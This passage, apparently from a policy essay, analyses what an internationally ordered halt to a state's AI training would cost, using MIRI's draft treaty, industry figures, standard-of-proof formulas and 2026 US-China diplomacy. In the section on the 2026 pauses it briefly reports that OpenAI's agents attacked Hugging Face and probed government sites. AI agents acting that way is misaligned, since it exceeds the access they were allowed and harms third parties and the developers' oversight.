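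Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in five is reckless, and that 60 per cent of reckless developers and 40 per cent of careful ones eventually build a model with a listed capability. Learning that a developer has built one raises the probability that it is reckless from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent. Suppose also that an official forecast had warned the developer, and that 80 per cent of reckless developers would go ahead without new precautions but only 20 per cent of careful ones would. Learning that the developer went ahead without them raises the probability from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. An official forecast can therefore make a later capability finding reflect much worse on the developer, even if the forecast contains no accusation.

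The stigma of a halt would also depend on the rule for ordering it. OpenAI decided separately that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. If an international body could order a halt only when it found the safeguards inadequate, every halt would imply criticism of the developer, and perhaps of the government supervising it. A rule that required a halt whenever a model reached a listed capability would imply less criticism, since even the most careful developer would have to stop. But it would also halt some well-protected programmes, so it would reduce stigma while imposing a heavier burden.

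### Prestige

A finding of danger may also be flattering to the state it concerns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, then announces the Critical rating in the next sentence. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the second Critical model as "a major leap in security research" and invites customers to apply for access. Neither page shows that OpenAI wanted the rating for publicity, and the company had accepted delays and restrictions because of it. But a buyer could easily read "Critical" as a mark of quality, and a government might be pleased that its laboratories had produced something the world considered dangerous.

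If so, the stigma term in the threshold formula could be negative for some states. With a burden of 3 and a harm of 1 from a missed finding, the threshold is 0.75 when the finding carries no stigma. If a mistaken finding brings prestige worth 1, so that *S* is −1, the threshold falls to about 0.67. The formula subtracts any benefit of a mistaken finding from its costs, so a halt becomes easier to order when the state would be proud of the reason for it, which seems odd.

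Prestige can also make an admission less reliable as evidence. Courts often trust admissions because they harm the person who makes them, but a company or government that gains standing from a danger rating has some reason to exaggerate. It has much less reason when the rating would lead to a halt, because it would then be giving up its programme for prestige. A body deciding on a halt should therefore be more wary of boasts that states made before any halt was expected than of admissions they make when one is likely.

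## What halting a national AI training programme would cost the state

No treaty in force lets an international body order a state to stop training AI because of what a system can do. The United Nations Security Council could probably order a halt by declaring a training programme a threat to the peace, much as it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment in 2006. But most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which can each veto the Council's decisions. Any estimate of what a halt would cost therefore has to start from draft treaties and what the AI industry spends and earns.

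### Two draft treaties

The early draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a limit on how much computation anyone may use for training. It used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a much longer draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress, potentially for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Scher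 and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposal does not exist.

Their draft contains several powers, with different triggers.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a large training run | More than 10^24 floating-point operations | Nobody; the ban is automatic | The size of the run |
| Refusal of a medium-sized run | Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | None specified |
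| Pause order | "Worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Monitoring that "indicates" them |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Suspected dangerous AI activities | The United States and China together | "Credible information" |
| Sabotage or military strikes | A project aimed at superintelligence | Any member state | "Credible evidence" |

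The pause order is the closest of these to a halt based on a capability finding. The technical body could issue one without finding that anyone had broken a rule, stopping one training run or a whole class of them until it thought they could safely continue. The draft sets no standard for how worrisome a capability must be, or for how sure the technical staff must be that a model has it.

Most of the other restrictions depend on how much computation is used. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their ban starts at a tenth of the amount of computation at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that probably exceeded the ban's threshold.

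A state that wanted to contest a pause order would have trouble finding a procedure, because the dispute article is designed for complaints by one state about another. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the complaint can go to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The article mentions no court and sets no standard of proof. The United States or China could veto a pause order against itself, but France or India could not.

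A pause order would probably carry little stigma, but defying the limits would carry a great deal. Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which according to the preamble would lead to the deaths of all people. Nobody would have to prove intent, which has been the hardest thing to prove in genocide cases. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. If stigma ever justifies requiring strong proof, it does so here, but the draft relies on a presumption instead.

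The draft also sets a low standard of evidence for using force. A member state with "credible evidence" of a superintelligence project could, as a last resort, destroy another country's AI hardware, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Credible evidence could easily be weaker than the United States' "highly suggestive" evidence in *Oil Platforms* that Iran had laid a mine, which the judges did not accept as proof.

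### Counting the burdens

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their plan, countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Some of these losses would fall mainly on companies, so adding them all together would exaggerate what the state itself loses.

A halt to training could leave investment idle, and the largest investment figures are for companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Not all of this spending is for AI, and a halt to training would not idle all of the AI equipment, because companies could still use their chips to run existing models.

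In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000, so equipping a single data centre with 100,000 of them would have cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them all idle for six months wastes about $310 million, not counting the building and staff.

The state might end up paying some of the cost of a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use eminent domain to move chips into monitored facilities, and the American constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

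Lost revenue would also fall mostly on companies, though the government would lose some tax. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives that annualised figure for the American company behind the Claude models. A halt to training would not stop those sales, at least at first, because Anthropic could keep selling the models it already had. But suppose a halt cost a company $10 billion in sales, of which a fifth would have been profit. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the treasury would lose $400 million. The country as a whole would lose more, because employees, suppliers and shareholders would also lose money.

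The state itself would bear the loss of military and commercial position, which may be the largest loss from a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has also been falling about threefold each year, so after a two-year halt, a rival might match the halted programme with about a ninth of the computation.

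TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks American laboratories need their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. It also describes American limits on the chips that Chinese buyers can get, and new restrictions on their access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. The United States did not have to prove anything to an international body before imposing these limits, so states can already slow a rival's AI programme without meeting an international standard of proof. An export control is milder than a halt, though, because it withholds one country's goods but leaves the other country free to use its own.

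The MIRI draft would subject states to intrusive inspection. A government would have to report every training run above 10^22 operations in advance and give the technical body access to all the code and data. Sixteen H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, so a university laboratory could cross the threshold. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could work as auditors inside organisations they considered risky. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Inspectors at a training facility could not remove data or storage devices, but they would still know what they had seen there.

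A state that joined the agreement would give up some control over its national policy. The technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods and would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Other states could still attack it later if they had credible evidence of a superintelligence project. Leaving would therefore be far harder than it was for Japan to leave the International Whaling Commission.

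The last two burdens come mostly from joining the agreement, and a state would bear them even if nobody ever ordered it to pause. A body deciding how much proof a particular halt needs should count only the burdens that the order adds. For most states, those would be idle equipment, lost sales and, above all, falling behind rivals.

### How people received the 2026 pauses

No state has gone through such a halt, but two companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' cyber abilities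 and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused more training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The pauses do not seem to have disgraced either company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Within days of OpenAI's September pause, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get that valuation, but it would be unlikely to have sought it if it thought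 the pause had ruined its reputation.

The criticism was mostly about the incidents that led to the pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, not into the decision to pause. But an Associated Press headline mentioned the pause together with one of the incidents, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and some readers probably took the pause as an admission that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

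The companies' pauses are weak evidence about a halt imposed on a state. OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again, and stopping made it look responsible. An order from outside would suggest that the government would have carried on if nobody had intervened. The pauses were also partial, and OpenAI could keep selling Astra. People seldom identify with a company as they do with their country, so a government could present a foreign order as an insult to the whole nation, much as Myanmar's government complained of an unjust accusation.

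A treaty could have the technical body tell a government privately what it had found and give it a few days to announce the halt itself. The government would then get some of the credit that a voluntary pause brings. The delay would have to be safe, which it might not be if the training run was close to finishing.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has rejected the idea of slowing AI down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers his September summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, after which Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 19 November he told Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI, which he calls "superintelligence" or "SI", was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful managing. He added: "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or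 stifle SI." The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

His administration relies on voluntary commitments at home. In December it met AI companies to follow up on an accord they had signed in September. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, says the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. The commitments it lists cover monitoring and auditing, and none gives anyone the power to stop training.

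China wants more international cooperation to develop and spread AI, and a halt would do more or less the opposite. In July Xi called for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation", encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

In September, the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which also announce a channel for reporting incidents. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI".

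On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on the day of Trump's APEC speech. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over AI chips was unresolved and that the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

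None of this gives anyone the power to halt a training programme, but it might still help with capability findings. A finding is more credible if both countries test models in the same way, and one government can warn another about a dangerous model without accusing it of anything. If the countries most likely to receive such warnings already trusted the tests, they would have less reason to suspect that a finding was a political attack.

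### A halt compared with a genocide finding

The table assumes a halt that follows a capability finding, not a finding that the state concealed training or defied an order.

| | Genocide finding | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Very severe | Slight, unless people infer recklessness |
| Duration | The finding is permanent | Weeks to decades |
| Reversibility | Revision only for a decisive new fact, and only within ten years | The body can lift the order, but lost ground may stay lost |
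| Reparation | The state may owe victims large sums | The state owes nothing |
| Effect on rivals | Little direct gain | A large gain if they can go on training |

A government might reasonably fear a genocide judgment more than a halt to its AI training, or the reverse. The judgment formally requires more of a state, but the halt may do the state more harm in practice. The International Court of Justice cannot enforce a judgment against Myanmar, while the MIRI draft is designed to make a halt very hard to evade, with inspectors at the data centres and a register of large chip clusters.

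The draft's articles on pause orders and disputes provide no compensation for a state that loses its lead to a mistaken halt.

Compensating states for mistaken halts would make the halts fairer, but it would not necessarily justify weaker proof, because it moves the loss to whoever pays. This lowers the total harm only if a loss does less harm when many countries share it than when one bears it alone. That is plausible for financial losses but much less so for a lost military advantage, which money cannot easily replace.

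### What the formula gives

A halt that carries no stigma has *S* = 0 in the threshold formula. With a burden of *B* = 3 and a missed-finding harm of *H* = 1, the threshold is 0.75, as in the earlier example. If *H* is 9 instead, the threshold is 3/12, or 0.25. The body should then order a halt when the probability of danger exceeds 0.25, even if the programme is probably harmless.

*H* has to account for the chance that a dangerous capability never does any damage. If a missed danger has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 120, the expected loss is 12. Subtracting the 3 that the state would lose in a justified halt leaves *H* = 9. A body can therefore be almost certain that a model has a dangerous capability and still be very unsure of *H*.

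### When nobody agrees on the danger

Experts disagree widely about *H*. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of superintelligence built with present methods, and Trump thinks the technology is almost completely good. If *H* were 97, a burden of 3 would give a threshold of 0.03, and a rumour might justify a halt. That would explain why the MIRI draft sets such a low standard of evidence.

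Even a compromise depends on what the governments average. Suppose half of them put *H* at 1 and half at 9. Averaging their thresholds gives 0.50, but averaging their estimates of the harm gives an *H* of 5 and a threshold of about 0.38. A body that is 45 per cent sure of the danger would therefore order a halt only if the governments had averaged *H*. They could settle this in advance by writing a threshold into the treaty for each listed capability, so that nobody chooses *H* with a particular country in mind.

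The disagreement also matters less when the evidence is strong. If the body is 90 per cent sure that a programme is dangerous, then with a burden of 3 a halt is justified whenever *H* is above about 0.33, which almost everyone who takes the danger seriously can accept. At 50 per cent, *H* has to be above 3, and at 25 per cent, above 9. Evidence that a finished model has repeatedly broken into well-defended systems may make the body close to 90 per cent sure, but a forecast about a planned training run usually will not.

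### Rivals and a low threshold

A low threshold of proof makes it easier for rivals to get a country's AI programme halted. They gain when it stops, and under the MIRI draft their intelligence agencies would supply much of the evidence. At a threshold of 0.25, as many as three in four halts could be mistaken even if everyone is honest.

Dishonesty makes this worse. Suppose one programme in five is dangerous, and an honest intelligence service is twice as likely to report a dangerous programme as a harmless one. Its report raises the probability of danger from 20 to 33 per cent, which is enough for a halt. But a report from a rival that would accuse the programme either way adds no information, so the probability stays at 20 per cent. A body that cannot tell honest reports from dishonest ones may halt a programme only because a rival wanted it halted. It should therefore want some evidence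 that does not come from a rival, preferably a test of its own.

A shorter halt does less damage if it is mistaken, but it does not automatically lower the threshold. If a halt lasts a quarter as long, *B* falls from 3 to 0.75. But if the halt only postpones the danger, and does so for a quarter as long, *H* may also fall, from 9 to 2.25, and the threshold stays at 0.25. A short halt helps if the body uses the time to test the model and can extend the order when the test goes badly. It then keeps most of the benefit of the longer halt, and the threshold falls to about 0.08.

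That depends on prompt review, which the draft does not guarantee. If the Director-General urgently changes the limits on computation, the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A pause order has no such time limit and lasts until the technical body thinks it safe to continue. Applying the thirty-day rule to pause orders would be a simple improvement, because whoever wanted to keep a programme closed would have to produce better evidence within a month. But inspectors need access to gather that evidence, and a government that refused it should not get its programme back merely because thirty days had passed.

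If every programme with the same capability has to stop, a country has much less motive to accuse a rival falsely, because it may have to stop too. Suppose the burden of 3 is made up of 1 for idle equipment and lost sales and 2 for ground lost to a rival. Halting both countries doubles the first part but removes the second, so the total burden falls to 2 and, with *H* = 9, the threshold falls to about 0.18.

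A common limit favours countries that are behind, since they can keep catching up until they reach it while the leader waits. This may be why Scher and colleagues list the effect on the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The vetoes are a bigger problem, because the United States and China could each block a pause order against itself, while other countries would have to obey. A smaller state would therefore have good reason to demand stronger proof, at least for orders that the two leading powers would never have to accept.
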